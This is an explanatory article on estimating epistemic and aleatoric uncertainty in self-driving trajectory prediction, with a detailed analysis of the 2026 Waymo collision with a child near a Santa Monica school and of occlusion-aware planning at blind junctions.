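The entropy formula used earlier for coins also works for an ensemble. The unknown J is now the weight setting, W, and the members stand in for all the settings that fit the data:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

or, for M members with predictions p₁ to p_M,

I(Y; W) ≈ H((1/M) Σₘ pₘ) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

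Take a car approaching a T-junction, where it must turn left or right, and an ensemble of two models:

| Model A (left/right) | Model B (left/right) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, the averaged prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models.

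An epistemic score of zero means only that the members agree. In the third row, they may agree because most drivers at this junction turn left, or because both learned the same mistake from the same recordings.

The variance of the members' average forecasts is a simpler measure of disagreement, but it can miss differences that matter on the road. Suppose one model gives the car equal chances of ending up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, and another predicts that it will certainly stop in the middle. Both average forecasts are the middle of the junction, so their variance is zero, but the entropy formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the same case for mutual information, which depends on the full shape of each prediction.

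### The nuScenes experiment of 2024

In 2024 most trajectory predictors modelled only aleatoric uncertainty. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues applied the entropy formula to three published predictors, LaPred, LAformer and PGP, in *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They used nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore.

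A trajectory can end anywhere on a plane, so the calculation takes more work than at the T-junction. The researchers modelled each member's predicted end points as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps. They drew random points from every mixture and computed each point's probability density under its own member's mixture and under the average of all the mixtures. The averages of the negative logarithms of these densities estimate the two entropies in the formula.

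Every ensemble had three members. The mixed ensemble had one of each predictor, and others had three separately trained copies or three dropout versions of one design. The researchers measured error as the average distance between the actual path and the closest of the five trajectories each ensemble proposed.

On the original scenes, the correlation with the error was 0.38 for the mixed ensemble's total uncertainty, 0.36 for the aleatoric part and 0.28 for the epistemic part. Robust Imitative Planning, a method from 2020, reached only 0.06 with the same ensemble, even though its calculation uses the trajectory the vehicle actually took. Single predictors, which have no ensemble members to compare, reached 0.15 to 0.27.

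Distelzweig and colleagues then altered the scenes to imitate faults in perception. They deleted three quarters of the lanes, set half of every vehicle's recorded history to zero, or reversed or shuffled the past positions of the vehicle whose path the ensemble had to predict. These changes increased the prediction errors. For the ensemble of three PGP models, the average error was 1.22 metres on the original scenes and rose by 0.55 metres with a shuffled history and by 4.52 metres with a reversed one. The mixed ensemble lost less accuracy than the single predictors in every comparison.

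These are the mixed ensemble's correlations between uncertainty and error:

| Scenes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Three quarters of lanes deleted | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Half of all histories set to zero | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Target's history reversed | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Target's history shuffled | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| All histories half zeroed, target's shuffled, lanes deleted | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

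Epistemic uncertainty tracked the error best when the target's past positions were in a nonsensical order. It tracked the error much less well when half of every history was missing, which could happen on the road if a parked truck blocked the view. Perhaps the ensemble members respond to missing data with similar default forecasts and so make similar mistakes, though the experiment didn't test this.

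The researchers also tested whether the uncertainty scores could be used to detect altered scenes. For most alterations, the median epistemic score was higher than the upper quartile for the original scenes. When half of the histories were missing, it exceeded only the median for the original scenes. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty was the best of the three scores for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

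This difference is real but not enough by itself for a usable alarm. An alarm set at the upper quartile for ordinary scenes goes off in a quarter of them and in more than half of the altered ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, at best about one alarm in 250 would correctly flag an unfamiliar scene. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the altered scenes.

Aleatoric uncertainty also increased in the altered scenes. Some increase is correct, so it doesn't necessarily mean the predictor failed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A predictor that receives a quarter of the lanes has less information, and even unlimited training on such maps wouldn't restore the missing lanes.

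### How weak is a correlation of 0.38?

A correlation of 0.38 means that a straight-line fit on total uncertainty would account for about 14 percent of the variation in error. This is better than it sounds, because chance limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose that forecasts typically miss by 1 metre in half of all scenes and by 3 metres in the other half, and that the uncertainty score identifies the two groups perfectly. If the misses follow a bell curve, some forecasts in the difficult group will still land close to the truth by luck, and the correlation between score and error will be only about 0.51.

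Later results are in the same range. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, October 2026) describes a network that forecasts a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning, which a simple physical model of a car converts into positions. On drone recordings of German highways, an ensemble reduced the average error over five seconds from 0.56 to 0.44 metres, while dropout reduced it only to 0.54. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for dropout. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2024, because the roads and the error measure differ and Chugh and Dorn split variance instead of entropy. Their test also contained no deliberately unfamiliar scenes.

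Like average error, correlation also says little about rare failures, because a missed warning in one scene out of 10,000 hardly changes it.

### Roundabouts, snow and new cities

Shuffled histories and deleted lanes are crude forms of novelty. In a shuffled track, the car jumps back and forth, so the track may be easier to detect than an unfamiliar real scene in which every vehicle moves plausibly. Two research groups instead trained predictors on some kinds of real driving and tested them on others.

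They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50 percent.

Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) ran two such tests on nuScenes in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. They trained on slower vehicles and tested on faster ones, then trained on Singapore roads without roundabouts and tested on Boston scenes with them. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble detected the fast vehicles with an AUROC of 0.69 for five members and 0.91 for ten. For the roundabouts, the AUROC was 0.55 with either five or ten members, little better than guessing. Adding members helps only if they disagree, and networks trained on the same recordings without roundabouts may not disagree when they encounter one.

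Their own method was evidential deep learning, which estimates how much training evidence supports a forecast. The predictor chooses among 64 candidate trajectories and assigns each a count. Every count starts at 1, and the network adds to it based on how many similar training scenes contained that trajectory. At a T-junction with two candidates, counts of 1 and 1 give a 50/50 forecast, and so do counts of 501 and 501. The ratio of the counts expresses the aleatoric uncertainty, and a low total indicates high epistemic uncertainty. For a scene unlike any training example, the additions shrink towards zero, so the total falls towards 64.

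The evidential model had an AUROC of 0.96 for fast vehicles and 0.84 for roundabouts, and it needed only one pass through the network. It also kept separate counts for the vehicle's past movement, the road layout and the surrounding traffic, so an engineer could see which of them was unfamiliar. However, its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the five-member ensemble's. In the test with slower training vehicles, its predicted position six seconds ahead was off by an average of 10.2 metres in familiar scenes, compared with 9.3 metres for the ensemble.

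The labels in the roundabout test describe whole recordings, so some of the Boston scenes show straight roads and no method could separate the two groups perfectly. Traffic also keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, and a detector might react to that instead of the roundabouts. However, the ensemble's inputs contained the same differences, and its disagreement barely changed in response.

*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) presents an evidential predictor that runs in real time. The predictor tended to assign high uncertainty to road users in complex scenes. This is useful, but a complex scene is not necessarily unfamiliar. A busy junction may appear thousands of times in the training data, and a scene as simple as a single pickup on an open road may be new.

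In April 2026, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis reported a larger test in *Forecasting the Past*, using the Shifts dataset, which has about 388,000 training sequences. Its test data include two cities missing from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. Two kinds of five-member ensemble had AUROCs of 52.1 and 50.9 percent, slightly below those of single models of the same designs. These ensembles used Robust Imitative Planning, the method that had also done badly on nuScenes, so the result doesn't show how the entropy formula would have performed.

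De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0 percent with a different approach. They divide the observed part of a trajectory in two and train an additional network to forecast the second half from the first. Because the second half has already been observed, the car can score this forecast immediately. The score is the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the error would change the network's internal values. The original predictor is unchanged, so its forecasts don't get worse.

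The loss itself, which measures how improbable the observed positions were under the forecast, gave only 51 percent. A simplified calculation suggests why the gradient might do better. If a forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a miss of 1 metre produces the same loss as a miss of 0.24 metres from a much more confident forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. But the gradient with respect to the predicted position is about 24 times larger for the confident forecast, so it may help identify confident mistakes that the loss doesn't distinguish from less confident ones.

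An AUROC of 71 percent means that a familiar scene scores higher than an unfamiliar one in 29 of 100 pairs. Some of these cases are harmless, since a dry, straight street in Ann Arbor may look much like one in the training data, and the predictor may forecast traffic there accurately. The label records where and in what weather the car was driving, but a planner needs information about whether the forecast is wrong.

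### Waiting to see where the vehicle goes

A car can check its forecast of another vehicle's path by observing where the vehicle went a second later. Guo and Su (2026) built a monitor on this idea in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*. They note that in unfamiliar scenes, errors often rise while the forecasts still look plausible and the reported uncertainty stays no higher than before.

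A large error by itself proves little. In three sets of real driving data, Guo and Su found that errors switch between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic, rarely on highways and very often among many pedestrians. Their monitor learns this normal pattern, compares each new block of errors with it and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + deviation from the normal pattern − allowance)

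After a brief disturbance, the allowance pulls the total back to zero, but a lasting change makes the total climb until it crosses an alarm threshold. With an allowance of 0.2, a threshold of 1 and a steady deviation of 0.5 (invented figures), the total rises to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2, triggering the alarm in the fourth block.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in unstructured city traffic. The better of two methods that scored each moment separately reached 0.74, 0.69 and 0.62, though neither was an ensemble. False alarms remain a problem, because at a setting that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar cases, the monitor also flags 24 percent of familiar ones on highways and 39 percent in unstructured city traffic.

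The delay in accumulating prediction errors matters more for safety. A car that has followed a strange vehicle for several seconds could detect repeated errors in its predictions and drop back, but a car that first encounters the vehicle at short range may have to brake before it has any errors to measure. Scores computed from a single scene are available immediately, so the two approaches could complement each other.

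### The dispute over the entropy formula

Some of these failures may come from the measure itself. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argued that mutual information has incoherent properties as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and questioned whether total uncertainty is a sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts. One complaint is that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises it.

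The trick coin from earlier, which is either two-headed or two-tailed, has a higher epistemic score (1 bit) than the coin of completely unknown bias (0.28 bits), although we know more about the trick coin. Similarly, an ensemble of two members that confidently contradict each other gets a higher epistemic score than an ensemble of many members whose predictions are spread evenly over every possibility.

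A defender can answer that the formula measures how much one would learn about the next outcome by finding out the unknown. For the trick coin, one would learn everything. This measure makes sense for deciding whether to gather information, but it is less suited to detecting ignorance in general.

The *Isotropic Approach* paper recommends splitting the variance of each outcome's probability. According to the paper, this avoids the objections, but it still ranks the coins in the same order, with 0.08 for the unknown coin and 0.25 for the trick coin. If complete ignorance means that every bias is equally plausible, changing the measure doesn't remove the complaint about this order.

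The same paper also makes the more practical objection that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the outcome itself is seriously ambiguous. Such ambiguity is common in traffic, typically at T-junctions. Researchers still use the formula, however. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for choosing which new examples to label. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be separated cleanly, but keeps mutual information partly because it has worked well in practice.

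The roundabout result suggests that a better formula would solve only part of the problem. Itkina and Kochenderfer measured disagreement by variance rather than entropy, and the variance still barely responded. If all ensemble members give nearly the same wrong forecast, any measure of disagreement will be low. Mixing different designs, as in the 2024 experiment, makes shared mistakes less likely, but members trained on the same recordings are still missing the same scenes.

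### From a score to a braking rule

A planner needs to turn uncertainty into a decision, and one way is to draw a region around each forecast that should contain the vehicle's true position with a chosen probability. Chugh and Dorn sized these regions by conformal prediction. They measured the forecast errors on 685 scenes held out of training and scaled the regions so that about 95 percent of the errors fell inside. On 2,747 further scenes, the regions contained the true position 95.4 percent of the time for the ensemble and 95.7 percent for dropout.

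This guarantee applies to the average over scenes like those used for the scaling. If 1 percent of scenes are unfamiliar and the region misses the vehicle in all of them, it can still contain the vehicle in 95 percent of scenes overall, because the method allows misses in 5 percent. The misses can therefore be concentrated in the scenes where they are most dangerous.

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested using a planner's uncertainty to trigger braking directly. The planner is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a path for the ego vehicle. At each moment, it generates 128 candidate paths from different samples of noise. If the speeds of these candidates vary by more than a set threshold, the car brakes.

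One trained network generates all 128 paths with the same weights, so despite the name they are not an ensemble in the sense used here. Their spread mostly reflects the range of driving that the network learned for such a scene. Wintel and colleagues write that variance alone can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Of the 100 most uncertain moments they inspected in one set of simulated drives, 83 involved interactions with other road users, and they attributed the high uncertainty in those moments at least partly to aleatoric uncertainty. They could see no clear cause for the other 17.

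On one simulated benchmark, the braking rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. Scores varied by 4 or 5 points between runs, and with 27 runs for each version, the gap could well be due to chance. On a second benchmark with denser traffic, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time on more routes, and its overall score dropped slightly from 62.6 to 61.9.

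## A child who came out between stopped cars

A trajectory predictor makes no forecast for a person the sensors haven't detected, so the uncertainty scores in those tests give a planner no information about someone hidden behind a stopped vehicle. On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had hurried into its path from between two vehicles. She had minor injuries.

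The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, released on 3 March 2026. Investigators had video from a school surveillance camera and from the car's own cameras. At about 8:30 a.m., the car let a passenger out on Pearl Street, at a stop sign in front of an elementary school, then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles had queued in the opposite lane, to its left, at the intersection it had just come through.

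The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through the right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo car. She moved towards the front of her vehicle and quickly crossed the road behind the fourth vehicle, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was driving at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the curb. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911.

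The weather was clear and the road was dry. But the Waymo car was approaching from the front of the queue, so the Suburban, a large SUV, stood between its sensors and the gap the girl came through.

The speed limit at the site was 25 mph. The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier, which is 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph. NTSB doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone. Going from 15 to 17 mph within 25 feet takes only gentle acceleration, so the car may have kept to both limits.

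### Where the accounts differ

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* mentions only a "tall SUV" that had stopped. The company's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which is consistent with the queue NTSB described. NTSB's version is probably more reliable, since its investigators had the video and NHTSA wrote its summary within five days of the collision.

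Whether the stopped cars were double-parked or queuing outside a school at drop-off time affects what a driver could have expected. A double-parked SUV may be empty, but the cars in a school queue are likely to contain children who are about to get out.

The police account also differed from Waymo's on the time and the injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* put the collision at about 7:40 and reported no injuries, while Waymo's crash report gives the time as 8:28. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries, and NTSB says she didn't need medical transport.

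NTSB's published account of the crash does not clear the Waymo car of reckless behaviour, although Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reported that the agency had done so. All aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and NTSB still labelled its account preliminary in September 2026. Neither NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a finding since then.

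### What the car could have inferred

Waymo says its technology detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. If so, the car had no direct evidence of her until then, but it did have plenty of indirect evidence that some child might come out. NHTSA lists the drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car had also just let out its own passenger in front of the school. A clock and a map are enough to establish the time and the school's location.

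Bayes' rule shows how such cues add up. It is easiest to use here with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(cue | someone steps out) / P(cue | nobody steps out)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone steps out of 1 in 100,000 queues of stopped cars just as the ego vehicle passes. Suppose also that 3 percent of all queues are next to a school at drop-off time, compared with 60 percent of the queues from which someone steps out. The likelihood ratio is then about 20, so the chance that someone steps out of a queue next to a school at drop-off time is about 1 in 5,000. If children on the sidewalk double the odds, and being close enough to the school for parents to let children out multiplies them by another 2.5, the chance reaches about 1 in 1,000.

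These later ratios have to be small because the cues overlap. On an ordinary street at noon, a group of children might multiply the odds by 10. At school drop-off time, children are likely to be there anyway, so seeing them adds less information. A crossing guard adds even less, and could lower the odds if most children cross where the guard is standing. Software that multiplied the ratio for each cue as if it had appeared alone would count the school's effect several times and slow the car far too much.

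Slowing down adds so little time that even a chance that sounds small, such as 1 in 1,000, can justify it. A queue of five vehicles is perhaps 120 feet long, and passing it at 12 mph instead of 17 takes 2 seconds longer. At 1 in 100,000, the car would be delayed about 56 hours in total for each person who stepped out. At 1 in 1,000, the total would be 33 minutes. A company could reasonably reject the first trade and accept the second, so the decision depends heavily on whether the software uses the cues.

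In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when a driver wrongly rules out a hidden pedestrian. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Waymo. The driver approaches a large object, such as a parked bus, at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph). If the driver starts with a 20 percent belief that a pedestrian is behind it, the driver slows down until the hidden spot comes into view and then speeds up again. If the belief is zero, the driver keeps going at nearly full speed, even though the assumed true chance is still 20 percent. Engström and colleagues call this false certainty and compare it to novice drivers who haven't yet learned how often pedestrians are hidden in such places.

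This was a model of human drivers, so it doesn't show what the software in Santa Monica had computed. The car's speed doesn't show that either. The car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because its planner had allowed for hidden children or perhaps because it was still accelerating after the turn. Researchers have built planners that slow the car where people may be hidden, including the one in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), but Waymo hasn't said publicly how its planner treats a queue of cars outside a school.

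### One mile per hour

Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. These two figures are enough to estimate how much a lower speed would have helped. For a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate,

v² = u² − 2ad

where u is the speed when braking begins, v is the speed after the vehicle has covered the distance d, and a is the deceleration. Taking the final speed as 6 mph, 2ad is 17² − 6² = 253, in units of mph squared. A car that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl if u² was less than 253, which means any speed below about 15.9 mph.

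The same formula gives the impact speed for other approach speeds:

| Speed when braking begins | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19.3 mph |
| 20 mph | 12.1 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 15 mph | stops short |

At 25 mph, the legal limit, the car would have hit her at more than three times the actual speed. At 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the braking distance to spare. If the car braked at 0.7 g, which is plausible for a hard stop on dry asphalt, the braking distance was about 12 feet and the margin would have been just over a foot.

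The margin is thin enough that the assumptions matter. Waymo rounded both speeds. If the car hit the girl at 5 mph, the threshold rises to 16.2 mph, and if it began braking from 16.5 mph and hit her at 6, the threshold falls to 15.4. Real brakes also take a moment to reach full force. The calculation assumes that braking starts at the same point on the road, but a slower car covers less ground between detecting someone and braking. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.7 g, the threshold would be about 16.1 mph.

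The formula also leaves out the girl's movement. She came from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car that started braking at 16 mph would have reached her path about 0.2 seconds later than the real one. At 8 feet per second, she would have moved another 1.7 feet by then and might have got clear.

At 15 mph the car could have stopped for a child who appeared at this distance, but that doesn't make 15 mph a safe speed for passing a queue. With only half as much room to brake, the car would have had to be going slower than 11.2 mph to stop in time.

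### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo says a peer-reviewed model shows that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much as the same car at 6 mph. If Waymo's comparison is right, its car's quick braking probably spared her a worse injury.

Waymo doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it. NIEON predicts how long an attentive person takes to respond to a surprising event, measured from when the event begins. The predictions are based on recordings of real drivers whose eyes were on the road, and the predicted response time is shorter when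 the situation develops faster. A second part of the model then calculates the result of braking, swerving left or swerving right.

In some ways this is a demanding standard. The model uses the best of the three manoeuvres, which a real driver would have to guess. Waymo also sets a shorter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. Kusano and colleagues say that no human driver performs at this level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

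Waymo had also tested for this kind of collision. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 simulated conflicts. Engineers had added cases in which pedestrians came out from behind double-parked vehicles, because the earlier tests, built for suburban streets, had few of them. In each group of scenarios, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on collisions and serious injuries, and it passed. A collision with a child counted as serious if the risk of serious injury reached 1.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for an adult pedestrian.

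But all of these tests begin with a conflict that somebody else has started, so they measure how well a driver reacts once surprised and leave out whether the driver should have slowed down beforehand. An example from Kusano and colleagues suggests that NIEON even uses the Waymo car's own approach to the conflict. When a new software release began slowing for a crossing pedestrian instead of passing close by, NIEON also started to evade at a different moment. If Waymo made the Santa Monica comparison in the same way, its attentive human was also driving past the queue at 17 mph.

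Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* makes the same distinction between anticipating and reacting. In an earlier study, simulated Waymo software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The NIEON comparison covered cases where "a conflict was entered", and in those the software avoided 75 percent of collisions while NIEON avoided 62.5 percent.

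Expectation enters NIEON through surprise, which both *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) and *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) define as a violation of what the driver expected. A parent who expects children to run out from a queue may react to the first glimpse of a shoe, while a driver who expects an empty road takes longer to understand what is happening. The 14 mph figure therefore also depends on what Waymo assumed the modeled human driver expected, which the company hasn't published.

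NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. It will also examine how the cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Waymo's comparison doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough, because a car can react better than any human and still have approached too fast.

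Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, studies the safety of self-driving cars. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he objected that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and never needed a panic stop. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's own figures can be used to estimate how much slowing down would have been worth. Suppose that the human brakes as hard as the car did, only later. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph uses up 17² − 14² = 93 of the available 253, so the human drives through the remaining 160, or 63 percent of the distance, before braking. At 0.7 g, that is a delay of about 0.3 seconds. A human with the same delay but a lower approach speed u stops short if

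u² + (160/17)u < 253

where the first term stands for the braking distance and the second for the distance covered during the delay. The condition holds below about 11.9 mph. At 13 mph, the human would have hit the girl at about 6 mph, just as the Waymo car did. On these assumptions, approaching 4 mph slower makes up for the human's entire disadvantage in reaction time.

Waymo's statement contains no data on how fast attentive people drive past that school at 8:30 a.m. The comparison is generous to humans if most of them drive at 20 mph, and unfair to them if careful parents drive at 12. Slowing down more often also has drawbacks. Engström and colleagues warn that overcautious driving can surprise other road users and create new dangers. It is also easy to pick the right speed after learning that a child ran out, but crash reports don't cover the many mornings when no child did.

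NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the information needed to settle the matter. It asked how the company maps school zones, how the cars detect children and groups of children, and how often each car has driven through a school zone. The agency also wants video of the 30 seconds before the collision, the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. These records could show whether the car had slowed for the queue, and whether its sensors had picked up the girl or an open door before she entered the gap. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on Waymo to share video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged. Waymo has replied to NHTSA's questions, but the public copy of its letter leaves out the answers.

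## Planning a path past a blind corner

Buildings and trucks can hide road users at junctions, much as stopped cars hid the girl in Santa Monica. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving Waymo cars at intersections. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. The collisions, which Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024, caused only minor injuries.

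Engineers have several ways of planning for such places, and a single junction with invented dimensions makes them easier to compare. A self-driving car wants to go straight across a main road whose traffic has priority. The road to the right is open and empty. To the left, a building hides the main road. Its corner stands 12 metres to the left of the car's path and 2 metres short of the lane that the car has to cross first, which carries traffic from the left. When the front of the car, where its sensors are, is x metres from this lane, similar triangles give the length of main road that it can see:

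view = 12x / (x − 2)

Most of the car's view of the main road opens up in the last couple of metres. The car sees 13 metres of the road from 25 metres away, 24 metres from 4 metres away, and 36 metres from 3 metres away. At 2 metres, the building no longer blocks any of the view.

### Guarding against the fastest hidden car

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) presents an early method for checking a path against traffic that might be hidden. The method finds each place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane leading into the car's path, and puts one virtual vehicle there. It gives this vehicle a range of possible positions, headings and speeds, and computes its reachable set at each future moment.

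Two limits bound the set of positions a hidden vehicle could occupy. The first is physical, since a vehicle with maximum acceleration a can depart from its original motion by at most ½at² after t seconds. At 10 m/s², that is 5 metres after one second and 20 after two. The second is an assumption that the vehicle follows its lane and stays below a certain speed, for which Orzechowski and colleagues suggest 110 percent of the speed limit. The autonomous car may follow a path only if its planner can verify that an emergency stop remains possible without touching the set.

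At the blind junction, the virtual vehicle starts at the edge of the view. If its top speed is 50 km/h, the set of positions it could occupy extends 14 metres further towards the crossing every second. The set still includes the starting point, because the vehicle may be stationary.

To be safe, the car must always be able either to stop before the lane or to get across before the virtual vehicle arrives. Suppose that it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. At a speed of v metres per second, it then needs D = v²/10 + 0.2v metres to stop, so it must make its decision D metres before the lane. If it goes on at the same speed, it has to cover those D metres and another 8, made up of 3 for the lane and 5 for its own length. Crossing is safe if

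top speed × (D + 8)/v ≤ 12D / (D − 2)

The left side is the distance that the hidden vehicle can cover before the car is clear, and the right side is the view at the moment of decision. Solving for v gives the highest safe approach speed:

| Assumed top speed of hidden traffic | Highest safe approach speed |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 15 km/h |

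In the second row, the car can decide as late as 3.1 metres before the lane. It sees 33 metres of road from there and needs 2.4 seconds to get clear.

Raising the assumed speed of a hidden vehicle from 30 to 50 km/h makes the car slow down by 10 km/h, but raising it from 50 to 80 slows the car by only 2 km/h more. At low speeds the car can postpone its decision until the view is opening up quickly, so slowing down a little more lets it see much more. This matters because drivers speed. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller examined drone recordings of 19,671 vehicles at intersections and roundabouts and found that 4.8 percent broke the speed limit by 20 percent. Assuming a speed of 110 percent of the limit leaves all of these vehicles out, and at this corner a much safer assumption would slow the car only slightly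 more.

At some junctions, the car can never prove that crossing is safe. Suppose that trucks are parked right along the edge of the main road, so the car can see only 25 metres to the left until its front is in the lane. Starting from rest at 3 m/s², it needs 2.3 seconds to cover the 8 metres, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 32 metres in that time. The car therefore keeps waiting and holds up the traffic behind it.

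Wang, Fernandez and Stiller call this a deadlock by occlusion. Their software breaks it by letting the car creep forward at about 1 metre per second, even into the lane, until its view is clear enough. They count creeping as safe, but it isn't safe in the original worst-case sense, because a driver on the main road has to notice the front of the car and slow down or steer around it.

The car can often shrink the reachable set by using its earlier observations. Suppose a parked truck hides 12 metres of the main road, and the car can see the road on both sides of the hidden stretch. If nothing enters or leaves that stretch for three seconds, any vehicle inside must be stationary or slow, since a fast one would have come out. A vehicle that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² over 12 metres reaches √(2 × 3 × 12) = 8.5 m/s, or 31 km/h. The car can use this as the maximum speed for the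 hidden stretch instead of the top speed for the whole road. According to Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, tracking hidden areas in this way keeps the same guarantee and allows more efficient driving.

A building that hides the road all the way to the horizon does not help in this way, because a fast vehicle could come into view at any moment.

### Leaving the decision until the view is better

Reachable sets make a planner too cautious when it plans far ahead. At 17 km/h and 25 metres from the lane, the car would need 7 seconds to clear it. A hidden vehicle at 50 km/h could cover almost 100 metres in that time, and the car can see only 13 metres. If the planner requires the whole path to avoid the current reachable set, it has to reject the crossing and prepare to stop, even though the car will have a far better view before it needs to commit to crossing.

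Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, removed much of this caution by treating the situation as a pursuit game. The hidden road user is a pursuer who knows everything and tries to cause a collision. The car has to choose its path without seeing the pursuer, but can react once the pursuer comes into view. The pursuer can therefore win only by getting too close for the car to escape before being seen. Of the places the pursuer could reach, the car has to avoid only those from which it could no longer escape after seeing the pursuer. The analysis handles one hidden pursuer at a time, and the car must still avoid every place that any others could reach.

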